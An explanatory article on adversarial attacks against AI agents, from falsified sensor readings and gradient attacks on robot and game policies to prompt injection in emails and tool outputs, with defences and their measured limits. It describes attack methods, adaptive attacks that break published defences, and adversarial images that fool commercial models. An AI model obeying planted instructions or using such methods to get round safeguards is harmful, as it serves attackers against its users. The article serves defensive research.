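# Defences against adversarial attacks on AI agents that assist people, and their limits

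## Agents that assist people, and how an attacker can interfere with them

In AI research, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and each action affects what happens next. Some agents act on a person's behalf. They keep a car in its lane, advise the operators of a power grid, move a robot arm for someone who cannot move their own arms, or read a user's email and answer it. An adversarial attack is deliberate interference that makes such an agent act badly, or act for someone other than its user. The attacker may falsify what the agent observes, override what it does, or change the surroundings it acts in. Researchers have published attacks of all three kinds and a large number of defences, but later attacks have broken many of these defences.

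A lane-keeping system is at level 1 on the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. The driver controls the car and the system gives limited support. The *state* includes the car's position and speed, the bend of the road, and the vehicles nearby. The system has no direct access to the state, only an *observation*, here a camera image and some sensor readings, which can be incomplete or wrong. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an *action*, such as a small turn of the wheel to the left. The car moves, which produces a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, before the loop repeats. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 86 studies, gives the example of a positive reward for getting closer to the destination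 and a negative one for a collision.

The *return* is the total reward over a whole run. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find a policy with a high return. The agent tries actions, often in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely. The algorithm learns only from the rewards, because nobody supplies the correct action for each step.

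A language model that uses tools works in the same loop of observation and action. If a user asks it to move a meeting to Thursday, its observations are the texts it reads, such as the calendar, an email or two, and perhaps a file with the attendees' names. Its actions are tool calls, such as a change to the calendar, or replies to the user. *ProgAgent* (2026), which describes a way of training such agents, defines the state as the databases, files and tools the agent works with plus the record of the exchange so far. At the end, a program checks the result and gives a reward of 0 or 1. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses nearly the same scheme, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats language models in general as policies that choose actions in such a loop.

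A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so anyone who writes that material may also be able to give the model instructions. This is an important security difference from a steering network, which can misread a road sign but can't follow instructions written on one.

### Where an attacker can enter

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each turn of the loop into four steps: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives its reward. An attacker positioned between the agent and the environment can replace the state, observation, action or reward at the corresponding step.

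An observation attack changes what the agent perceives without changing the true state of the world. For example, a car may be in the middle of its lane, but an altered camera image causes the policy to make an unnecessary steering correction. In a formal model of this attack, the policy chooses an action based on the altered state, while the next state of the world depends on the true one. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such an attack has no effect unless it changes the agent's decision. An action attack replaces or alters the action after the policy chooses it but before it takes effect. For example, the policy outputs a left turn, but the steering motor receives a command to turn right.

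The attacker can also change the agent's surroundings instead of tampering with its inputs or outputs, for instance by putting an object on the road or driving another car. The agent then accurately perceives surroundings that the attacker has manipulated. This is often the easiest kind of attack. Demontis and colleagues describe an experiment in which conspicuous printed stickers stopped a robot from grasping objects, which requires no access to the robot's sensors.

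Attackers target rewards and training data mostly while the agent is still learning, since a finished policy usually no longer changes with its rewards. In one experiment in the same survey, an attacker who knew nothing about the policy disturbed the learning just by occasionally flipping the sign of the reward. Others have planted a hidden trigger during training, a pattern that causes bad behaviour whenever it appears. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list the policy itself as a target.

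For language-model agents, *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot touch the model or the software around it and controls a single channel, which might be the user's request, the agent's stored memory, or outside material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions planted in such outside material to make the agent serve someone other than its user. The paper writes it as an observation containing the attacker's text, which puts it in the same place on the loop as a doctored camera image. The comparison is imperfect because a planted email really is in the inbox. Strictly speaking, the attacker has changed the surroundings, and the agent observes them correctly but errs by obeying the planted instructions.

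### Why one falsified step can be enough

An agent's wrong action changes the state and therefore every later observation, whereas an image classifier's wrong label doesn't affect the next image. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show this with Pong, a video game in which a paddle returns a ball. Disturbing the image while the ball was far from the paddle had no effect, but disturbing it as the ball arrived made the paddle go down instead of up, and the agent lost the point. In five Atari games, attacking only when the policy strongly preferred one action over the others did as much damage as attacking every frame, with a quarter of the attacks. They could also lure an agent step by step into a state they chose, with a success rate above 70%.

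Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the number of steps an attacker needs to falsify. Their attacker first trains a network to predict the next few states. It then compares the wrong actions it could induce at each step and attacks only when the predicted damage passes a threshold. In a car-racing simulator, where damage meant distance from the middle of the road, a single falsified step was enough to cause a crash. In one run, the attack came at step 64 and the damage followed at step 67. Pong and Breakout required two falsified steps. In the car-racing simulator, attacks timed by Lin and colleagues' rule needed about 80 steps out of 400 to do equal harm.

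These conditions favour an attacker, because the agents are undefended and run in simulators, and the attacker knows enough about the policy to predict its moves. The repeated cycle of observation and action can help either side. Most steps in Pong are harmless, and an agent that makes a small mistake gets another observation a moment later and can correct it. But a defence that catches 99% of falsified observations may still be inadequate if the attacker needs only one to get through and can choose when to try.

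### Threat models and gradient attacks

Whether an attack counts as realistic depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Demontis and colleagues sort the attacker's knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the network's weights. A black-box attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Attackers rarely have full knowledge, but white-box tests are useful because they put an upper bound on the damage. A black-box attacker often trains a substitute network, develops an attack against it, and then tries the same attack on the real target.

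The attacker's changes also need a limit, or the question becomes trivial. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image a uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. This limit is called the *attack budget*. For observations, researchers usually write it as ε, and it is most often the largest change allowed to any one number in the observation. Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also limit how many steps the attacker can interfere with.

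Given a budget, the standard way to spend it is a gradient attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the observation as a list of numbers, one per pixel, θ is the network's weights, y is the right answer, and J measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the error grows as the pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the error. The attack needs only one pass of the same calculation that trains networks.

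Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because networks are close to linear. In a linear function, moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A typical Atari agent takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Changing each number by 0.001, which is invisible on its own, would change a linear function's output by about 28 times the average absolute weight.

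Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and, if the result is outside the budget, moves it to the nearest permitted point. PGD needs more computation than a single step but finds stronger attacks, because a network is only roughly linear and the best direction changes along the way.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use FGSM against trained reinforcement-learning agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three different learning algorithms. FGSM requires a correct answer, which a game doesn't supply, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and computed the change that made it less likely. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 on every frame cut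 the score by half or more in many cases. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, but those trained with DQN, the oldest of the three, tended to do worst. Attacks computed on a separately trained policy, even one trained with a different algorithm, were weaker but still reduced performance significantly in most of the games.

Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is saved. An attacker couldn't make such a change on a screen or in front of a camera; they would already need access to the software that passes the image to the network. Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that make large changes to a few pixels, and the results were more worrying. In Pong, the best attack was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

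Vision models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used plain PGD on public image-recognition networks to alter pictures, then fed them to commercial models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the models mistake one person for another or let sexual images through a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Most of the tests involved a single question about a picture, not a long chain of actions. In one set, shopping assistants recommended the attacker's product, and an agent that buys things from photographs has the same weakness at every step.

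### Attackers that learn

FGSM and PGD are methods for falsifying a single observation. They don't determine when to attack, or which wrong action will do the most harm twenty steps later. McMahan and colleagues proved that when the agent's policy is fixed, this larger problem has the same form as the agent's own decision problem, with the agent now part of the attacker's environment. At each step, the attacker observes the current situation, picks one of the manipulations available to it, receives a reward (often the agent's reward with the sign reversed), and observes what happens next.

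The formal version treats the four moments described above as separate steps, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current turn. This makes the attacker's problem a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of the loop when the decision-maker can see the full state. Any method that solves such problems will therefore find the best possible attack. An attacker that knows the policy and the environment can plan, and one that knows neither but can watch and interfere can learn by trial and error. Under mild conditions, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of possible states and observations. That number is enormous for camera images, so in practice attackers settle for approximate solutions, as do the people who train agents.

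Sun and colleagues had already built an attacker of this sort. Their "antagonist" is a second network that selects when to interfere and which wrong action to induce. It is trained with a standard algorithm on the negative of the victim's reward. On four simulated robots, it needed between one and five falsified steps, at about 4 milliseconds each, to cut the return sharply. An attacker that learns to defeat a given agent in this way is a *learned adversary*. The idea also applies to language, where gradients help less because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks on other language models.

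The defender has a harder job than the attacker. McMahan and colleagues describe the defender's problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent's designer commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it. The best defence is the policy with the highest return under the worst attack that the attacker could mount in reply. Finding it is NP-hard in general, even approximately, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Observation attacks make the problem hard, because an agent that can't trust its observations has to reason about what the true state might be. If the agent can always see the true state and the attacker can interfere only elsewhere, there is an efficient method for tasks of fixed length. It starts from the last step, works out the attacker's best reply to each possible action, chooses the action that leaves the agent best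 off, and then does the same for each earlier step in turn.

They illustrate the attack and the defence on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent has 20 steps to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It earns 1 point for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a square of lava. Without an attack, the best policy scores 3. The attacker can act only in two regions, at the top right and the bottom left. Observation attacks reduce the score to −100, changes to the agent's position reduce it to 0, and action attacks reduce it to −160. The defended agent takes a path between the two regions and scores 3 whatever the attacker does.

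The result is neat, but the setting favoured the defender, who knew exactly where the attacker could operate and happened to have a safe route of equal length. McMahan and colleagues accept that even an optimal defence may be useless against a powerful enough attacker. The guarantee covers every attack in the set the designer specified, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but no attacks outside that set.

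### Kinds of defence and kinds of test

Practical defences work either at training time or at run time, and a designer can use both. A *training-time defence* changes how the policy is learned. The main one is *adversarial training*, in which the agent trains while under attack so that it learns to cope. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried an early form by retraining a Pong agent on images altered with FGSM, which made it more resilient to FGSM. A *run-time defence* leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a safeguard around it, such as a filter on the observations, a detector that raises an alarm, or a limit on what the agent is allowed to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides defences for language-model agents by whether they intervene in the text, the model or the execution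 of actions. Retraining the model is a training-time defence, while input filters and checks on execution are run-time defences.

How well a defence works depends heavily on the attacker. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence it meets, such as a published list of prompts that fooled an earlier model. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round 13 defences whose own designers had tried to test them adaptively, and no single strategy would have worked on all 13. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a defence is sound,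 because the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

An *unforeseen attack* is one outside the set of attacks that the designer defined, trained on or tested against. This is separate from whether the attack is adaptive, because an adaptive attack can stay entirely within a known threat model and a crude static attack can be one that nobody considered.

Mądry and colleagues' experiments on images show that training a network against one attack may not protect it against a different or stronger one. Networks that they trained on FGSM attacks with a large ε had no resistance to PGD, even with the same budget. Training on PGD worked much better. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.3, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, while the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised ε a little above 0.3.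 However, it held up fairly well against attacks that limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, even though it had never met such attacks in training.

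## Training simulated robots to withstand falsified sensor readings

Much of the research on training-time defences uses simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Four are standard, all from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, a single leg that moves by jumping; Walker2d, a pair of legs; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Ant, which has four legs. The robot observes a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds (11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant) and responds with motor commands. Most of the reward is for moving forward. A return (total reward) of 3,000 on Hopper means a long run of steady hops, a return near zero usually means an early fall, and a strongly negative return on Ant or HalfCheetah means that the robot ran the wrong way. At every step, the attacker may change each reading by up to ε, which is typically 0.05 to 0.15, where 1 is roughly the normal spread of a reading.

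### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard mathematical form of this kind of attack, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It extends the ordinary loop of states, actions and rewards by giving each true state s a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent instead. For the robots, B(s) contains every list of readings in which no number is more than ε from its true value. The attacker is a function ν that picks one member of B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

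For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest attacker is the solution of

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees ŝ, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the world then moves from the true state s to s′. The false state ŝ affects the calculation only through the agent's choice of action. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the right values. In a small problem, it is therefore possible to compute exactly how much the strongest attacker can hurt a given policy. Finding the best policy is much harder, and they use a three-state example to show why.

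The states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.99, the best policy without an attacker is to move in state 1 and stay in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 from any starting point.

An attacker that can show the agent any state can reduce the best ordinary policy's return to 0 from every state. When the agent is in state 1, the attacker shows it state 2, so the agent stays and gets no reward. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the attacker shows it state 1, so the agent moves and again gets no reward. The same attack works on every deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves in another, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are always staying, which has a return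 of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, and always moving, which has a return of about 33 from each state.

An agent that flips a fair coin at every step, whatever it sees, gets 50 from each of the three states. The attacker can't influence it, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the observation. No deterministic policy does as well from state 1. This is why the best policy may have to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary decision process of this type. An agent that moves with a probability of 10% and otherwise stays does better than the coin-flipping agent, getting about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states.

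Also, no policy is best in every state. To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. If it has any chance of moving when it sees state 1, the attacker can lower its return by showing it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3. So it must also stay in state 1, which means it earns nothing when it starts there, while the coin-flipper gets 50. The designer has to decide which starting states matter more.

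The example is extreme because the attacker can replace any state with any other, so the observation is worthless. A robot whose readings are off by a few per cent faces a much easier task. The example also assumes an agent without memory, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies that use past observations may avoid the problem.

### How much return the attacker can take

The coin-flipper loses nothing because a false observation doesn't change what it does. Zhang and colleagues extend this to policies whose behaviour changes only a little. Their measure of change is the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of actions. If an agent turns left 60% of the time on the true reading and 61% of the time on the false one, and otherwise turns right, the distance is 0.01. Write D for the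 largest such distance over all states and all false states the attacker may show. Then, from any starting state,

lost return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · (largest reward, ignoring its sign) · D

The squared term is there because a changed action can affect everything that happens afterwards, and the attacker can change the action at every step.

The bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in front of D is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001), or 19,802, so a 1% shift in the action probabilities allows a loss of 198. Returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible loss is 200. To guarantee a loss below 10, the designer would have to keep the shift under about 0.05%. The bound is more useful for short tasks. With γ at 0.9, the constant is 182, and a 1% shift allows a loss of 1.8 out of a possible 20.

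So the theorem is a good reason to train policies that respond smoothly to their observations, but it guarantees almost nothing about a robot that has to walk for a thousand steps. Whether smoothness helps such a robot has to be tested experimentally.

### Why naive adversarial training failed

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which works for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried it on simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. An undefended Hopper robot had a return of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under their strongest attack. When they attacked half of the training steps, Hopper's return without an attack fell to 174, and when they attacked all of them it fell to 6. Walker2d, another simulated robot, didn't learn to walk.

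One reason is that the training attack used the wrong criterion to choose false readings. PPO learns to estimate how good each state is, V(s), but not how good each action is in a given state, so the attack searched for the false reading ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Such a reading describes a bad state, but it does harm only if it makes the agent act badly in its actual state. A steady robot told that it is about to fall may make only a slight correction. Attacks during training also make learning unstable, because a robot that keeps falling early on collects few rewards to learn from.

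Training can prevent the collapse under some attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that a Hopper trained against this type of attack still scored a respectable 2,755. But under the strongest attack it scored 291, less than the 636 of a robot with no defence. The attacks used in its training had been too weak to prepare it for stronger ones.

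### Penalising changes of action

SA-PPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the training runs unattacked and adds a penalty for policies that respond sharply to small changes in the readings. The policy network outputs a mean for each motor command, and the agent draws the actual command from a bell curve around that mean. If the width of the curve is fixed, a false reading can only shift the mean. The penalty for one state s is

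½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ is the list of means and Σ holds the squared widths. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and keeping it small also keeps the total variation distance small.

Each round of training starts with ordinary runs in the simulator. For every state in those runs, the algorithm searches the permitted readings for the one that changes the motor commands most. It multiplies the penalty by a weight κ, adds it to the usual PPO objective, and adjusts the network to earn more reward and react less to the worst false readings.

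A plain gradient search that starts at the true reading never moves, because the penalty there is at its minimum, zero, and so the gradient is zero too. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or use *convex relaxation*, which computes guaranteed limits on what the network can output for any reading in B(s). Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the original code implemented the noisy search incorrectly, so that early in training it behaved nearly like the plain search. Most later research code in this area builds on that code and contains the same error.

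SA-PPO still worked far better than naive adversarial training. With the noisy search, its return on Hopper was 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest one. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 readings, the return rose from 884 to 6,074 under attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without one.

A similar penalty for Atari games, combined with convex relaxation, made it possible to prove that some individual actions would stay the same under any permitted attack. When attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255, this was proved for every action in the Pong test games and for 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner, a more complicated game. For most tasks, no such proof covers the whole return, because it would need limits on how the environment reacts to each changed action.

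*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents RADIAL, which also uses guaranteed output limits, in this case to compute a pessimistic version of the PPO loss. PPO estimates whether each action in a training run turned out better or worse than expected. RADIAL computes the loss using the lowest probability that any permitted false reading could give to a better action, and the highest it could give to a worse one. The result is an upper limit on the loss under attack, so reducing it should also reduce the real loss. RADIAL trains on κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the pessimistic one. Setting κ to 1 gives standard training, and lower values give more weight to robustness.

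Neither method accounts for the later effects of an attack. SA-PPO penalises a changed motor command equally whether it makes the robot stumble or makes no difference, and RADIAL evaluates only one step at a time. An attacker who plans over many steps can exploit this.

### Stronger attacks, and training against them

Four attacks have become the usual tests for these robots, and all of them stay within the same budget ε.

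The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack, from the 2020 paper, searches for the reading that changes the agent's action distribution the most, whether or not the change does any harm. SA-PPO uses nearly the same search in training. In the *robust Sarsa* (RS) attack, from the same paper, the attacker first observes the trained policy and learns to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. The attacker then looks for the reading that makes the agent choose a low-value action. "Robust" refers to a penalty that keeps the attacker's estimates smooth, since jumpy estimates would misdirect the search.

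SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network to attack the agent. This network receives the true state and outputs a change to each sensor reading, clipped to the budget. It needs no access to the agent's network. An undefended Ant robot normally scored 5,687. The RS attack cut its score to 268, and the robot hardly got anywhere. SA-RL cut it to −872, because the robot ran in the opposite direction.

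In PA-AD, the attacker network only chooses a target action, and a one-step gradient attack (FGSM) then finds a sensor reading that pushes the agent towards that action. The network has much less to learn this way, because robots usually have far fewer motors than sensor readings.

Zhang and colleagues also used their learned adversary for defence, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent trains against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against the fixed agent, and the two keep alternating. Unlike the attacks in naive adversarial training, this attacker is trained to account for effects many steps ahead and is retrained as the agent changes.

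They argue that a smooth network isn't enough, because the policy itself can be fragile. Their example is a small grid with a goal and some traps, where the agent's policy is an exact table rather than a neural network. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one square can repeatedly steer it into a trap, even though the agent is perfect under normal conditions. They also computed a policy with a small memory against the same attacker, and it got almost the full reward. An agent that remembers where it was and what it did has some evidence about where it is now, even if the current reading is false.

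For this reason they also gave the robots a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps. Memory alone did not help, as an undefended HalfCheetah with a recurrent network still fell to −886 under the strongest attack. On the same robot, ATLA with memory scored 2,485, SA-PPO alone scored 3,028, and ATLA with both memory and the SA-PPO penalty scored 4,806. On Ant, ATLA with memory scored only 716, and adding the penalty raised this to 3,765. The combination had the highest score under attack on all four robots, which supports their view that a fragile network and a fragile policy are separate problems. ATLA's drawback is the extra computation, since the attacker needs its own runs in the simulator.

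### Worst-case values and a weaker training attacker

WocaR, a method from 2022, tries to get the benefit of a far-sighted attacker without training one. It learns a second value estimate Q, which stands for the return the agent can expect if an attacker interferes from the next step onwards. Andam and colleagues give the target for this estimate as

r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and A(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could make the agent take there. Guaranteed output limits make it possible to work out A(s′) without running an attack. If one of those actions would topple the robot, the low value of that action passes back to the steps that led there, and the agent learns to avoid situations in which a small deception is dangerous.

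The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. As published, WocaR also includes a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO, but gives it more weight in states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Andam and colleagues found that the original code leaves these weights out.

*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents BARPO, which goes back to training under attack but with a deliberately weaker attacker. At the lower level, the attacker looks for the false reading that changes the agent's action distribution the most, much as in the MAD attack. At the upper level, the agent acts on those readings in the simulator and learns to get the highest return it can. The full version also adds the ordinary, unattacked objective with a weight κ. BARPO's agent acts on the false readings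 and learns from what happens next, whereas SA-PPO only penalises the change they would cause in the agent's commands.

Li and colleagues prove that, for attackers that follow the gradient and cause small changes, the lost return is at least proportional to the change in the action distribution, up to smaller terms. This makes the change a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for harm. They consider the imperfection an advantage, for reasons related to how robustness reduces ordinary performance.

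In December 2025 they compared BARPO with three older defences. They trained 17 agents per method, reported the one with median performance, and ran six attacks on it: random noise, an older attack based on the agent's value estimates, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the six attacks.

| Robot | PPO, no defence | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | BARPO |
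|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (ε = 0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

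All four defences help a great deal, and BARPO keeps the highest return under the worst attack on every robot. On Hopper, its lead over SA-PPO is only 54 points. Even with BARPO, the worst attack cuts the robots' return by between a third and nearly two thirds, although it shifts no reading by more than 15% of its normal spread.

A defence can look much better than it is if the tests leave out the attack that damages it most. On Hopper, WocaR scores 3,629 without an attack and 3,150 under MAD, but only 1,171 under RS. BARPO likewise drops from 3,437 under MAD to 1,340 under RS. MAD is a weak test for these methods in particular, because they train against the same kind of change that it searches for. The most damaging attack on Hopper was SA-RL for the undefended robot, PA-AD for SA-PPO, and RS for WocaR and BARPO, so no single attack would have found the worst result for all four.

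### The cost in ordinary performance

Agents trained against the strongest attacker tend to perform worse when nobody is attacking them. Li and colleagues measured this by training the same robots for the highest worst-case return, which is also the aim of ATLA. The return without an attack fell from 3,081 to 2,101 on Hopper, from 4,662 to 2,095 on Walker2d, from 5,048 to 1,412 on HalfCheetah, and from 5,381 to 1,709 on Ant. Attacks hardly affected some of these agents. Ant's worst return was 1,648, nearly the same as its return without an attack. But if attacks are rare, that protection isn't worth losing about two-thirds of the normal return.

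Penalties can also lower ordinary returns. In the 2021 experiments, SA-PPO cut HalfCheetah's ordinary return from 7,117 to 3,632. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty's weight, κ, but no value they tried matched the robustness of ATLA with memory. At the highest weight, the ordinary return fell to 1,436.

Li and colleagues argue that robustness and performance need not conflict as they do in the three-state example. They use a variant of the state-adversarial process in which the attacker may only show false states that have the same best action as the true one. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that, under this restriction, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack, so robustness does not require giving up performance. The restriction rules out the three-state example, where the conflict arises because the attacker can confuse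 states that need different actions. It is less clear how well the restriction fits a real robot. A leg that is about to touch the ground may need a different command from one that already has, and a small error in the sensor readings could hide the difference.

Even if a policy exists that is best in both respects, training may not find it, because training improves the policy in small steps and stops where no small step increases the return. That point may be far from the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training and worst-case training both converge only to such stopping points. They argue that the strongest attacker makes the problem worse because it greatly lowers the value of fragile policies but barely affects robust ones. Robust policies are then separated by fragile ones with very low returns, so an agent that reaches a poor but robust policy can't move to a better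 one. A HalfCheetah that shuffles along safely would have to pass through fast but fragile ways of running before it found a fast and stable one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

Nobody can draw this terrain for a network with thousands of weights, so the toy problem is only suggestive. Changing the attacker gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the strongest attacker with BARPO's weaker one, and left out the extra term for ordinary performance, the unattacked return rose by between 75% and 156%, depending on the robot. The worst-case return also rose, by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the others. If the agents had already been at the limit, a gain in one should have meant a loss in the other. At least part of the lost performance therefore comes from the training method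 and not from the task. Some of the conflict remains, however, since adding the term for ordinary performance made Walker2d and HalfCheetah perform better without an attack but less robust with one.

### Attacks that keep the task solvable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also blame overly strong training attacks, but vary the attack's strength from moment to moment. Their example is a grid with a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when an attacker corrupts nearly everything it sees. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible however long training lasts, so the agent learns nothing about crossing. Weakening the attack at every step would solve this, but would teach the agent little on open ground.

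An attack is acceptable only if the agent's best response to it can still recover a fraction α of the gap between the best return without an attack and the best return under the worst permitted attack. Suppose that from some state these returns are 100 and 20. With α at 0.6, the best response must still be able to get at least 20 + 0.6 × 80, or 68. In a large problem these best returns are unknown, so a network learns to estimate the return for each attack size, based on a slightly outdated copy of the agent. At each step the algorithm finds the largest attack size that meets the target, then picks a random size on a scale set by that size. Attacks are therefore weaker in states where mistakes would reduce the return more.

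A lower α also makes the agent more cautious. As a rule of thumb that follows from their analysis, the agent should switch to a safer route when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. That threshold is 1.5 times the loss when α is 0.6, and about 0.43 times the loss when α is 0.3.

The experiment used HalfCheetah and started with an agent that could already run. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. The agent trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns than agents trained with attacks of constant or random size, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested.

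Each agent trained on attacks of a constant size was robust at that size but did noticeably worse against much larger or much smaller attacks. An agent can therefore overfit to the size of an attack even when the type of attack stays the same. Training on random sizes gave broader protection, though less than the adaptive method did. The experiment covers one robot with three training runs per setting, and the main results use the same gradient-based attack in training and testing. It doesn't show how these agents would perform against learned adversaries such as SA-RL and PA-AD.

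### Robustness without running attacks, and a harder test

Andam and colleagues propose a method called Advis, for adversarial importance sampling, that uses ordinary, unattacked runs to estimate the return under attack. Importance sampling evaluates one policy using recorded runs of another. If a run contains an action that the policy being evaluated would choose half as often as the recorded policy, the run counts half as much. The run's weight is the product of these ratios for all its actions, so two actions with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8 give a weight of 0.4.

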